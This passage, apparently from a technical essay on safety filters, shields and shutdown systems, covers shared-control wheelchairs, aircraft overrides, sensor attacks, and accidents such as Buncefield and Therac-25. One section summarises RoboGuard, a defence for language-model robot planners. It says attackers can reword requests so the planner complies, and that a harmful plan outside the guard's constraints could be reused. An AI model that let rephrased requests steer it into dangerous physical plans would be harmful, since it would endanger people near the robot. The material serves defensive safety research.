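A limit on the total risk would prevent this. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no shield can enforce such a limit without sometimes interfering with someone who would have respected it anyway.

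Their proof works roughly like this. Suppose the river forks, and the current carries the boat into the west or the east branch with equal probability. Each branch has a safe channel and a fatal one, and the total risk may not exceed 50%. A person who would take the fatal channel in only one branch is within the limit, but a person who would take it in both is certain to be wrecked. Once the boat is in one branch, the shield cannot observe what the person would have done in the other. If it allows the fatal channel in both branches, it fails to stop the person who always takes it. If it blocks the fatal channel in either branch, it overrides a person who would take it only in that branch and is therefore within the limit.

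A designer therefore must decide what the shield assumes about situations it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes safe behaviour there, and in their experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Their *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst. It guarantees the limit, but in practice it permitted the same actions as a shield that requires certainty. They also build shields from records of past behaviour. These shields keep the guarantee and permit more actions as the records grow. If both the person and the automation may be wrong, the optimistic assumption is hard to justify.

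### A wheelchair with a model of its user

Another approach is to predict the person's mistakes and design the automation to compensate for them. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, do this for a wheelchair whose user has to cross a room to the exit while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves around it at random. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* improves the method and tests it with five people in a simulation.

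The room is a grid, and there is no average of "up" and "right" on a grid. The researchers therefore blend probabilities instead of commands. In state s, the user chooses action a with probability σ_h(s, a) and the automation chooses it with probability σ_a(s, a). The blend is

σ_ha(s, a) = b(s)σ_h(s, a) + (1 − b(s))σ_a(s, a),

where b(s) is the user's weight in that state. The computation has four steps:

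1. Record people steering the simulated wheelchair, and infer σ_h from their choices.
2. Calculate the probability that σ_h alone gets the wheelchair to the exit without a crash.
3. If this is too low, find the σ_ha that meets the requirement while changing the user's probabilities as little as possible.
4. Solve the blending equation for σ_a, which tells the automation what to do.

On a grid of 8 by 8 squares, the model of one participant reached the exit safely with a probability of 0.546, below the required 0.7. The improved method met the requirement while changing the user's probabilities by no more than about 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the earlier method. Stricter requirements change the user's behaviour more. In a second task, where people directed a patrol drone, a requirement of 0.9 with little time allowed changed some probabilities by as much as 0.6.

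The 0.7 applies to the model of the user, and the real user may behave differently. Suppose that going straight on from a certain square would hit the vacuum cleaner. According to the model, the user goes straight on 20% of the time, while the automation always turns left. With equal weights, the probability of a crash is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The table shows how this probability changes if the model is wrong.

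| User goes straight on | Automation goes straight on | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time, as modelled | never | 10% |
| always | never | 50% |
| always | always | 100% |

Picking a move from the blended probabilities is equivalent to choosing at random between the user's move and the automation's, with the weights as the odds. If both moves lead to a crash, no weighting can prevent it. A small weight for the user does limit the damage the user can do alone. With b = 0.1, a user who always went straight on would crash 10% of the time at this square.

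The 2019 paper lists as limitations its assumptions that the user is trying to complete the task, behaves consistently and does not adapt to the assistance. The last assumption seems especially doubtful. A person who notices that the wheelchair corrects mistakes may steer less carefully, just as the Uber operator stopped watching the road.

More data would solve only part of the problem. The researchers calculate that 1,060 demonstrations are enough to be 99% sure that the model's success probability is within 0.05 of the true one. But that probability describes how the person behaved during the demonstrations, and is weak evidence of how the same person would behave when tired, confused or malicious. The shield on the boat needs no such data, because it blocks the same moves whoever is steering.

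### Robots that plan with language models

Some robots take requests in everyday language. A language model turns each request into a plan, which is a list of steps such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the cup". Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can sometimes phrase a request so that the model complies anyway. The plan is then dangerous for the same reason as the request, so the automation offers no independent protection, just as an autopilot offers none when it follows a dangerous order.

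In the 2025 paper *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues present RoboGuard, a guard that works in two stages. First, a separate language model uses a description of the robot's surroundings to turn general safety rules into specific constraints. This model never receives the user's request, so the wording that misled the planner cannot mislead it too. It writes the constraints in *temporal logic*, a formal notation for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen.

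In the second stage, conventional software checks the plan against these constraints. If the plan violates any of them, the software computes a new plan that satisfies the constraints and stays as close as possible to the original.

Suppose one rule is not to block emergency exits, and the robot's map lists door 2 as one. The first stage could turn this into the constraint "never put anything down at door 2". If the planner then proposes to pick up a crate, carry it to door 2 and put it down there, the software finds that the last step breaks the constraint. The robot might carry the crate to the door but not leave it there.

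The second stage offers the same kind of guarantee as a shield, since no plan that breaks a constraint can pass a correct check. The first stage has no such guarantee, because it relies on a language model to interpret each rule for a particular place. If the map does not label door 2 as an emergency exit, the software may have no constraint protecting it and would then approve the plan with the crate.

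Rephrasing a request doesn't change the first stage's input, so it does little to help an attacker whose plan breaks a constraint. But if an attacker finds a harmful plan that the constraints don't cover, they could probably use it repeatedly until someone corrects the rules or the map.

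## How much authority the protective system needs

A filter or shield stops a dangerous command before it reaches the actuators. On some machines this is impossible, because the driver's foot or the pilot's column acts on the machine directly. The human, the automation and a *protective system* (any filter, backup controller or shutdown system that acts separately from both) then all act on the machine at once. The protective system can oppose a dangerous command but not block it, so it needs enough control authority to overcome the command.

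### The game condition

Let w be the combined effect of whatever the human and the automation command, and u_p the protective system's command. Both have limits. The protective system can guarantee safety from every state in a set K if K lies inside the safe set and passes this test:

for every state in K and every w the sources can produce, there is a u_p that keeps the state in K until the next command.

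This is a game between the protective system and the sources. The largest K that passes the test consists of the states from which the protective system can stay within the recoverable set, whatever the sources command.

The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the wall. Its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s², which would stop it in 25 metres. But if the driver keeps a foot on the accelerator, which can still add as much as 2 m/s², net braking falls to 6 m/s². The car then needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. Better software would not help, because the protective system is already braking as hard as it can.

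If the driver let go within about 1.2 seconds, the car would still stop in time. But that isn't enough to satisfy the game condition, which has to hold for every command the driver can give.

If the driver can add an acceleration a, the car needs v²/(2(8 − a)) metres to stop from speed v. The table shows how quickly this distance grows with a when the car is travelling at 20 m/s.

| Driver can add | Net braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed at a wall 30 m away |
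|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 m/s² | 25 m | stops in time |
| 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 6.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 50 m | 12.6 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 100 m | 16.7 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 0 | no distance is enough | 20 m/s |

A protective system that has to allow for this opposition must start braking earlier for all drivers, including those who would never oppose it. Alternatively, it could cut the engine, which would remove the driver's 2 m/s² and make 25 metres enough again.

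Besides being strong enough, the protective system has to measure what the sources are doing, because in the test it picks u_p after w. Suppose the car must steer between 6 and 14 degrees left to pass the broken-down lorry, and the driver can add up to 5 degrees in either direction. A protective system that measures the driver's steering can always bring the total to 10 degrees left. Without that measurement, it needs a single angle that works whatever the driver does. That angle must be at least 11 degrees left in case the driver steers right, and at most 9 in case the driver steers left, so no angle works.

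### When some actuators work against the others

In 2021 a software failure fired the thrusters of the Nauka module after it had docked with the International Space Station. The station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters countered them until Nauka ran out of fuel. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) uses this incident to introduce the general question of whether a machine can still be brought to its target when some of its actuators may do anything within their range and only the others can be controlled.

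They write the machine as

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where u is the command to the actuators that still obey, w is whatever the others do, and A describes how the machine moves by itself. They call a machine *resilient* if it can reach every target from every starting state, whatever w is. The mathematics is the same whether w comes from a broken thruster or from a person, as long as the limits on w are known.

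Their method subtracts the strongest opposition from the available control. What remains is the set

Z = {z : the obedient actuators can produce z − Cw for every possible w}.

If the obedient actuators can push with a strength of 8 in either direction and the hostile ones with 2, then Z, the set of net pushes the obedient actuators can guarantee, runs from −6 to 6. A theorem by Hájek, which Bouvier and Ornik extend to arbitrary targets, shows that the machine can reach a target despite the hostile actuators exactly when a machine without hostile actuators could reach it using only the commands in Z. If the hostile actuators can produce a push that the obedient ones cannot match, Z is empty, and the machine cannot reliably return even to its resting state.

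A machine with control left over in every direction may still be unable to reach some targets. If the machine is unstable, a large enough deviation grows faster than the remaining control can reduce it. If the machine settles back to rest by itself, the remaining control may be too weak to move it to a distant target. Most machines have one of these properties, so Bouvier and Ornik also compute which targets remain within reach.

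An aircraft can have many actuators and still be unable to outweigh a hostile one. In a model of a fighter jet, the other actuators can outweigh any single hostile control surface, but not hostile thrust vectoring, which swivels the engine's exhaust. Thrust vectoring affects the jet's rotation more than all the other actuators combined.

Safety requires more than resilience. A car that can also reverse is resilient against the driver's 2 m/s² of acceleration, since it can stop after 33.3 metres and then drive back to any position. But it would still hit a wall 30 metres away. The theory covers reaching a target, and Bouvier and Ornik leave avoiding dangerous states along the way to future work. Resilience also assumes working sensors on every actuator, including the hostile ones.

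### What opposition costs

Even a machine that wins the contest pays for it in time. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, give a simple formula for machines that stay where they are when every actuator is off. Suppose one actuator turns hostile, and the others together are λ times as strong as it is in the direction in which it pushes. Before the fault, everything pushes together with a strength of λ + 1. Afterwards, only λ − 1 remains, so in the worst case the machine takes

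(λ + 1)/(λ − 1)

times as long to reach its target. With λ = 3 it takes twice as long, with λ = 1.5 five times, and with λ = 1.1 twenty-one times. A protective system that is only slightly stronger than its opponent wins in theory but may be far too slow to prevent a crash.

In a simplified spacecraft model with 14 thrust components, Bouvier and colleagues found that the craft could tolerate losing control of any one of eight of them. The worst of these losses made it up to 6.8 times slower. In an example from the 2022 paper, the opponent is an office worker who opens a door and window by hand while the building's controller tries to cool three rooms. In the worst case, the controller needs 2.6 times as long as normal. If the worker takes over the central heating and air conditioning instead, it needs 4.7 times as long.

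Overcoming an opposing command also takes energy. Suppose two motors drive a cart, its speed is the sum of their contributions, and each motor uses energy in proportion to the square of its contribution. To travel at speed 1, each motor contributes 0.5, and together they use 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 units per second. If one motor contributes −1 instead, the other must contribute 2, and they use 4 + 1 = 5 units per second, ten times as much. *Energetic Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2024) derives the worst-case total energy when control of one actuator is lost, and *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) extends the question to machines with nonlinear equations. The 2025 paper also connects the extra energy to fuel consumption, which matters for an aircraft that has to hold a safe course against its pilot's commands until it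 can land.

Designers can plan from the start for actuators that work against the machine. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020) looks for the least redundancy a machine needs to withstand them. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (2023) uses the theory to determine which thrusters a spacecraft can lose control of and still complete its mission.

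### The stabilizer against the elevator

MCAS moves only the stabilizer, so it cannot stop a pilot from pulling back on the column, which moves the elevator. Letting MCAS control the elevator too would require the FAA's approval, according to Curran and colleagues.

In a simplified aircraft, let p be the strongest nose-up effect the pilot can produce and m the strongest nose-down effect the protective system can produce. A good pilot can always outweigh a faulty protective system only if p is greater than m, and a working protective system can always outweigh a dangerous pilot only if m is greater than p, so no design can guarantee both. In the two crashes, the original MCAS ended up with the greater effect. Boeing's revision gives the pilot the greater effect.

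A protective system can at least monitor how close it is to running out of control authority. Eraslan and colleagues use a measure called *capacity for maneuver*, the share of an actuator's range still unused. Brakes supplying 6 m/s² of deceleration out of a possible 8 m/s² have a quarter of their capacity left. In one of their schemes, the pilot takes over from the autopilot when this reserve runs low. That makes sense if damage has weakened the controls, but handing over control is the wrong response if the reserve is low because the pilot is opposing the system.

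### Intercepting the pilot's commands

A protective system could block the pilot's commands, as cutting the engine did in the car, instead of overpowering the pilot. *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, a paper by Driscoll, Roy and colleagues from NASA and the aerospace company Honeywell, examines what blocking commands would take on an airliner with one pilot on board and a support crew on the ground.

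The term "rogue pilots" here covers pilots who are hostile or suicidal, and those whose illness has the same effect. Seizures, for example, have made pilots push a rudder pedal all the way down and then jam it there when their foot slipped. The UK records 30 to 40 pilot incapacitations in a typical year. An airliner with a single pilot must be able to cope with incapacitation, so its designers have to plan for some seemingly hostile actions too.

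The ground crew's commands could enter the aircraft at any of three levels:

- the flight management system, which plans the route;
- the autopilot, which holds altitude, heading and speed;
- the flight and engine controls, which move the control surfaces and set the thrust.

A delay in the radio link matters least for commands at the top level, but a pilot can undo those commands at a lower level. On the Germanwings flight, a ground crew could have reset the autopilot's altitude, but the co-pilot could then have disconnected the autopilot and flown into the mountain by hand. Commands at the lowest level have the most authority, but delay affects them most.

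Even a protective system with full control of the lowest level would leave a rogue pilot with many options. Driscoll and colleagues list the landing gear, fuel distribution, brakes, thrust reversers, electrical power and the heating that keeps ice out of the airspeed probes. Misuse of each has contributed to a catastrophe, so the protective system would have to intercept commands to all of them.

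In one possible architecture, the "Porcupine", central override boxes have a separate wire to every point they need to control, which may be more wires than would fit on the boxes. In another, a new network connects the boxes to a small remote agent inside each aircraft system. Both designs have to reach the same points.

Both also need at least three copies of the override box. With only two, the designer faces the same choice as with MCAS's two sensors. Obeying either box lets a single faulty one issue a false command. Ignoring the boxes when they disagree is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and no landing gear position is always safe, since the gear must be up in fast flight and down for landing.

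Circuit breakers are harder still, because a breaker must be open if a short circuit could start a fire but closed if something essential needs the power. Tolerating one stuck breaker requires replacing each breaker with four, and an airliner has a lot of breakers.

In *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance*, Driscoll extends the analysis to onboard automation. He considers a system that could take over from an incapacitated crew too invasive and expensive to add to existing aircraft, though possible in new designs. The override would also connect systems that are now separate, so one fault in it could disrupt them all at once.

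### Whether the human should have an off switch

A protective system that the human can switch off cannot guarantee protection against that human's dangerous commands. Without an off switch, a fault in the system can cause a crash like the MCAS crashes, and the human, unlike the pilots in those crashes, would have no way to shut the system off.

Driscoll and colleagues argue that every design has to make this choice. A ground crew able to override a rogue pilot could also override a good one, if the crew turned hostile or someone hacked the link. Giving authority to whichever side is behaving well doesn't solve the problem, because whoever or whatever judges which side that is then has the final say. Before the aircraft flies, the designer has to decide who or what that will be.

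They lean towards giving the pilot authority. They argue that a ground crew is no less likely than a pilot to turn hostile, and perhaps more likely, since its members would not die in the crash and could bring down several aircraft. Outsiders are also a danger. In 1999, 18 people in the UK impersonated air traffic controllers by radio. Driscoll asks why on-board automation should be any less prone to going wrong than a crew. Curran and colleagues also want pilots to be able to disable SA-MCAS if its algorithm causes problems. But their own list of threats includes malicious pilots, who would switch it off.

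The Germanwings crash is the first argument against an off switch, but confused pilots are also a problem. The Air France pilot may have doubted a genuine stall warning, and a pilot with such doubts could switch off protection that was about to save the aircraft. An off switch is also useful only if someone is ready to use it. Driscoll and colleagues cite tests by Audi in which drivers took 3 to 7 seconds on average to take control, even with flashing lights and spoken warnings. At 20 m/s, a car covers 60 to 140 metres in that time.

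Which side is right for a particular machine depends largely on how often each failure happens. Suppose that faults in the protective system would crash one flight in a million if nobody intervened, and that pilots switch the system off in time in nine cases out of ten. The off switch then saves 9 flights in 10 million. It is worth having unless pilots crash more often than that because they disabled protection they needed. If engineers make the faults a hundred times rarer, the switch saves only 9 flights in a billion, and the harm done by a few malicious or confused pilots could outweigh the benefit.

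Nine out of ten may also be optimistic. Of the three 737 MAX crews who faced a false reading, only one used the cutout switches successfully, and the Ethiopian crew used them too late to trim by hand. An off switch helps only while the human can still recover the machine without the protective system.

Airbus and Boeing give their protective systems different amounts of authority. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, where computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, the normal mode enforces limits on bank, g-force and angle of attack that the pilot cannot override. Boeing's 777 resists a pilot who approaches such limits, but the pilot can exceed them by pushing or pulling hard enough.

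Airbus's limits have exceptions. The Air France A330 lost its stall protection when its airspeed readings became inconsistent. This kept the computers from acting on bad data, but it also removed the protection just before the pilot needed it. The limits also restrict only how the aircraft flies, so they don't prevent a pilot from flying it into the ground. The Germanwings aircraft, also an Airbus, stayed within them as it descended steadily into a mountain.

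Other designs let the human override the protective system but make accidental overrides harder. Haptic control screens out light or careless inputs because the human has to push harder than the automation. But pushing hard doesn't show good judgement, since a pilot having a seizure may also push very hard. Auto GCAS lets the pilot intervene during a recovery, and the X-62's software let its test pilot keep partial control near the altitude limit.

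Emergency autoland systems let more people turn the automation *on*. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* that passengers in this small aircraft can start the system from several places in the cabin. The technology is also spreading to larger aircraft. According to Daleo (2026) in *Embraer’s Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Obtains Triple Certification*, Embraer describes the Phenom 300EV as the first light jet and the largest business jet certified with Garmin's Autoland.

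Keeping the system off until someone switches it on works well when the pilot is unconscious and a passenger notices. It also makes the system easier to justify, since a fault matters less in a system that is off on almost every flight. But if the system can also switch itself on, as it did on the King Air in Colorado, the part that decides when to do so has to be reliable on every flight.

A designer can also limit what the protective system can do. If it can only brake a car, its worst fault is an unnecessary stop. That can be dangerous with a lorry close behind, but much less so than a fault in a system that can also steer and accelerate. Denying the driver an off switch is therefore easier to defend when the system can only brake. On an airliner in flight, no single command is as safe as braking usually is in a car, so a protective system with enough authority to stop a rogue pilot could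 also crash the aircraft.

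## Keeping the protective system's sensors and logic independent

A protective system with enough authority to stop both the driver and the automation can still fail to act, because it responds only to data from its sensors. If it shares those sensors with the automation, a single fault can give both systems wrong data.

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, but its radar reads 40 metres. The driver keeps pressing the accelerator, and the automation brakes too gently. The filter from the earlier example, with α = 1, would require −6 m/s² at the true distance. At the reported distance, it computes a margin of 15 metres instead of 5 and requires only −2 m/s². The table shows the car's motion if the radar keeps reading 10 metres too high.

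| Time | True distance | Reported distance | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | 25 m | −2 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 20.3 m | 30.3 m | 18.4 m/s | 21.2 m | −4.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 11.7 m | 21.7 m | 16.1 m/s | 16.2 m | −5.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 4.3 m | 14.3 m | 13.3 m/s | 11 m | −6 m/s² |
| 1.9 s | 0 m | 10 m | 11.1 m/s | 7.7 m | −6.3 m/s² |

After about 0.4 seconds, even full braking cannot stop the car in time. It hits the wall at 11 m/s while the filter still reads 10 metres to spare. Without the filter, it would hit at about 21 m/s. Every command the filter sends meets the barrier condition for the reported distance, so its own calculations do not reveal the error.

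### Errors of a known size

If the designer knows that the radar is never wrong by more than 10 metres, the filter can subtract 10 metres from every reading, but the car then stops 10 metres short of the wall when the radar is accurate. More generally, a filter can work out every state consistent with the measurements and pass only commands that are admissible in all of them.

Sometimes no such command exists. In the earlier example with a lorry close behind and a wall 45 metres ahead, the car had to brake at between 4.4 and 5 m/s². If the radar can only place the wall between 35 and 55 metres away, the car would have to brake at 5.7 m/s² to be sure of stopping in time, and braking that hard would cause a collision with the lorry. Braking at 4.7 m/s² would avoid both collisions, but the filter can't establish that from its data.

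*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from each image, and an attacker can alter every pixel by a small amount to distort the estimate. At each step, the filter computes the range of estimates the network could have produced for any image within the attacker's limit, and adds the network's ordinary error. It then checks the steering command against every state in that range. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway under an attack that otherwise steered it off, and each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute.

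The proof needs one steering direction that is safe in every possible state near the runway's edge. No such direction would exist if the possible states stretched from the left edge to the right. The proof also assumes a limit on the attacker, and a stronger attack could defeat the filter.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proposes a barrier function that the designer can construct without knowing how large the errors are. However, Rober and colleagues point out that robust barrier functions may only keep the machine inside an enlarged version of the safe set, which for the car could extend past the wall.

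### How many wrong sensors a machine can correct

A broken or hacked sensor may be wrong by any amount, so no fixed margin is enough. The usual remedy is to add sensors and work out which ones are wrong. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that for machines described by linear equations, this correction always fails once half or more of the sensors are corrupted. At best, a machine can correct one wrong sensor out of three or four, or two out of five or six.

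For example, two of four distance sensors might read 30 metres while the other two read 40. Either the car is at 30 metres and the second pair is wrong, or it is at 40 and the first pair is wrong. More readings won't show which pair is wrong if the false distances fall at the same rate as the true ones.

Only sensors that can tell two states apart count toward the exact condition. A machine can correct any q wrong sensors if and only if, for every pair of different states, more than 2q sensors would at some point read differently in the two states. If 2q or fewer would, an attacker could make the data identical by corrupting half of those sensors in one state and the other half in the other. At 20 m/s, a speedometer gives the same reading whether the car is 30 or 40 metres from the wall, so a car with two distance sensors and five speedometers cannot correct a constant error in even one of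 its distance readings.

A machine that compares two sensors detects no fault if both give the same wrong reading. If a machine takes a majority vote of three sensors, and two wrongly read 40 metres while the third correctly reads 30, it uses 40 and may report the accurate sensor as faulty. SA-MCAS's air-data checks don't rely on a vote, but they do rely on other sensors. Sensors can agree on a wrong reading without an attacker, because ice, fog or a shared calibration mistake can affect all sensors of one type.

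Switching off when the sensors disagree is a poor response for a protective system. Bergstra and Burgess note that if MCAS were meant to prevent stalls, an "out of order" signal as the aircraft approached a stall would be as critical as a false signal that there was no danger.

### When the data fit more than one state

A filter can sometimes keep a machine safe without identifying which sensors are wrong. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, simulated a vehicle on a flat surface with eight sensors, two for each of four measurements: its position and speed along each of two axes. An attacker falsified three of the sensors. The data then fitted four different states, and the true one could not be determined. The filter required each command to satisfy the barrier condition in all four states, and the vehicle stayed inside its permitted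 square.

The same vehicle shows that half is only an upper limit. With eight sensors, it might seem able to correct three wrong ones, but it can't correct even one wrong position sensor, because only two sensors measure position along each axis. Its speed is easier to recover because it can also be calculated from the change in position. Tan and colleagues can therefore guarantee in advance that the vehicle will stay within a speed limit despite any attack on one sensor. To keep the vehicle within a fixed area, the filter has to check during operation that all the possible states start inside the area and that one command works for all of them.

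The method in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of the groups of sensors that might fail together. For each group, the robot estimates its state without those sensors. One of the estimates then contains no corrupted data, so a command that is safe for all the estimates is safe for the robot, with a probability that the designer chooses. If no command is safe for all of them, the robot compares the estimates with others that leave out two groups at once, and drops the estimates that don't match. This works only if the sensors left after removing any two groups still determine the state. The method kept a mobile robot away from obstacles under faults that made an ordinary learned barrier function fail.

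These limits assume that any sensor might be corrupted. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, considers the case where the designer knows that an attacker can't reach some of the sensors. If those sensors alone are enough to tell whether the machine is close to danger, the monitor still works when all the others are wrong. In an example from mobile phone networks, three trusted sensors raised the number of corrupted measurements that a Simplex monitor could tolerate from two to six. The monitor also doesn't need the full state. For example, a filter for the wall needs the car's distance and speed but not its position in the lane.

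Trusting the sensor's data link is not enough. Al-Eryani notes that a device can accurately report a condition that an attacker has deliberately created. For instance, warming a thermostat with a hairdryer produces an authentic reading that misrepresents the room's temperature. If a monitor reacts whenever danger is possible, an attacker can also trigger the fallback by making danger look possible. A false report of a wall 20 metres ahead would make the car brake fully, even with a lorry behind it.

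### A learned perception system with a simpler one beside it

A driving system based on machine learning can miss an obstacle for reasons nobody can predict or rule out. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs such a system with a simple detector that finds obstacles by geometry in data from a lidar, a laser scanner. The detector is certain to find any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the scanner and the software. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, it would be sure to find a 0.7-metre obstacle at 30 metres. A car braking at 8 m/s² can stop within 30 metres from about 22 m/s, so the formula also limits the car's safe speed.

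Perception Simplex, an earlier version of Synergistic Simplex, kept the simple detector separate from the learned system. The detector had no lane information, so the car often stopped for obstacles beside its path. Synergistic Simplex lets the detector use the lane boundaries the learned system finds. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

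Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination. They made the learned system miss every obstacle.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | none | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | none | 7 of 10 |

Neither protected design completed a route with an obstacle in the lane, because a run ended when the car stopped. In a separate test, the simple detector passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could route around it, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

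Borrowing information from the learned system makes the simple detector less independent, so Bansal and colleagues prove when it is allowed. The simple detector may use lane detection because lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's output. It may not use a program that prepares data for the learned obstacle detector, because one fault in that program could make both detectors miss an obstacle.

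The guarantee covers missed obstacles, provided the lane boundaries are right. If the lane boundaries are wrong and an obstacle is also missed, borrowing the boundaries is riskier than full separation. Suppose a lane error leads to a dangerous plan 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the simple detector 40% of the time. When both errors occur, the paper's formulas give a 60% chance of a dangerous plan without protection, 20% with Perception Simplex and 36% with Synergistic Simplex.

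That case may be less rare than it seems. In the tests, one neural network detected both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar input, so a fault in the network or its input could corrupt both. The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that the obstacles stand still. The learned system and the simple detector both use lidar, so a lidar that reported 40 metres instead of 30 could make both fail.

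### Shutdown systems in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants use stricter separation. A control system keeps levels, temperatures and pressures where the operators want them, and a separate shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves. If a tank's level passes a limit, for example, the shutdown system closes the inlet, whatever the operators and the control system are commanding.

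The protective system needs its own sensor, logic and valve. A faulty shared sensor could keep both systems from detecting the high level, a crash in shared logic could stop both, and a shared valve could jam open when either system signaled it to close. The rule is usually a simple threshold, which engineers can test far more easily than a filter with a model of the whole plant. Designers often build the valves so that a spring closes them if the power fails.

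This arrangement suits plants because stopping the flow usually puts them in a fallback state. A rough equivalent in a car is a brake with its own radar and computer.

Engineers estimate the risk that remains by counting *protection layers*. The estimate is

accident frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where f is how often the initial event happens, and each p is a layer's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Suppose a tank would overfill once every ten years without protection, operators miss one alarm in 10, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

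As with human and automation failures, the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is one event that makes several supposedly separate components fail together, such as a calibration mistake repeated on every sensor. A standard correction assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures are of this kind. For two identical components that each fail with probability p,

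probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Without the correction it would be 0.0001. The next table adds a third component by the same method, raising the last term to the third power.

| Identical level switches | All fail if independent | All fail if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 930 |
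| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The third switch adds almost nothing, because the shared failures disable it along with the other two. A different kind of switch, made by another manufacturer and maintained by another team, would probably help more because it would lower β.

A layer can also fail from the same cause as the event it is meant to stop. If the tank overfills because its level gauge is stuck, an alarm that uses the same gauge will not sound. The operators' layer then fails every time, so its failure probability in the frequency calculation for these overfills has to be 1 instead of 0.1.

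### Buncefield

On the night of 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an official account by the joint regulator for major hazards, describes how the tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. All three of the tank's alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded as the level rose. The control room staff normally relied on the alarms, and the supervisor did not notice that the tank was still filling. The gauging system could also compare the expected and actual movement of fuel in a tank, but staff had apparently not set this function up correctly.

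The last layer was an independent switch, set above the alarm levels, that should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded its own alarm. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not explained this to the installers, who seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in or fall into a position that disabled the switch after a test.

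The tank overflowed at 5:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for five days. Courts later convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million, according to *Buncefield response*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, one of the regulators.

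The switch was separate from the gauge, as the arithmetic requires, with its own sensor and alarm. Separation didn't help because the switch was not working and nobody knew. With the invented figures from the tank example, both layers would have a failure probability of 1, so the tank would overflow once every ten years instead of once every 10,000. There had been warnings about the gauge, which had stuck intermittently since August, but the Competent Authority found that neither the site's managers nor its contractors had responded effectively.

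### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares it with the earlier Therac-20, which had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop an unsafe beam. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied more on software for these functions and did not carry over all of the Therac-20's protective hardware, so the program that set up the treatment was also responsible for much of the protection.

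Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The Therac-20 had related software faults, but it still had hardware interlocks, which kept those faults from injuring anyone. The comparison is unusually direct evidence for an independent protective layer, since the two machines shared some code.

The manufacturer's safety analysis had missed the problem. It counted only failures of the computer's hardware, not errors in the program. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying either figure. Multiplying unjustified probabilities like these across layers of protection cannot produce a sound result.

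People were also a weak layer of protection. When a patient in Georgia told the technician that the machine had burned her, the technician said this was impossible. The manufacturer gave hospitals similar assurances after later overdoses. Like the Uber operator, they trusted the machine too much to correct its errors.

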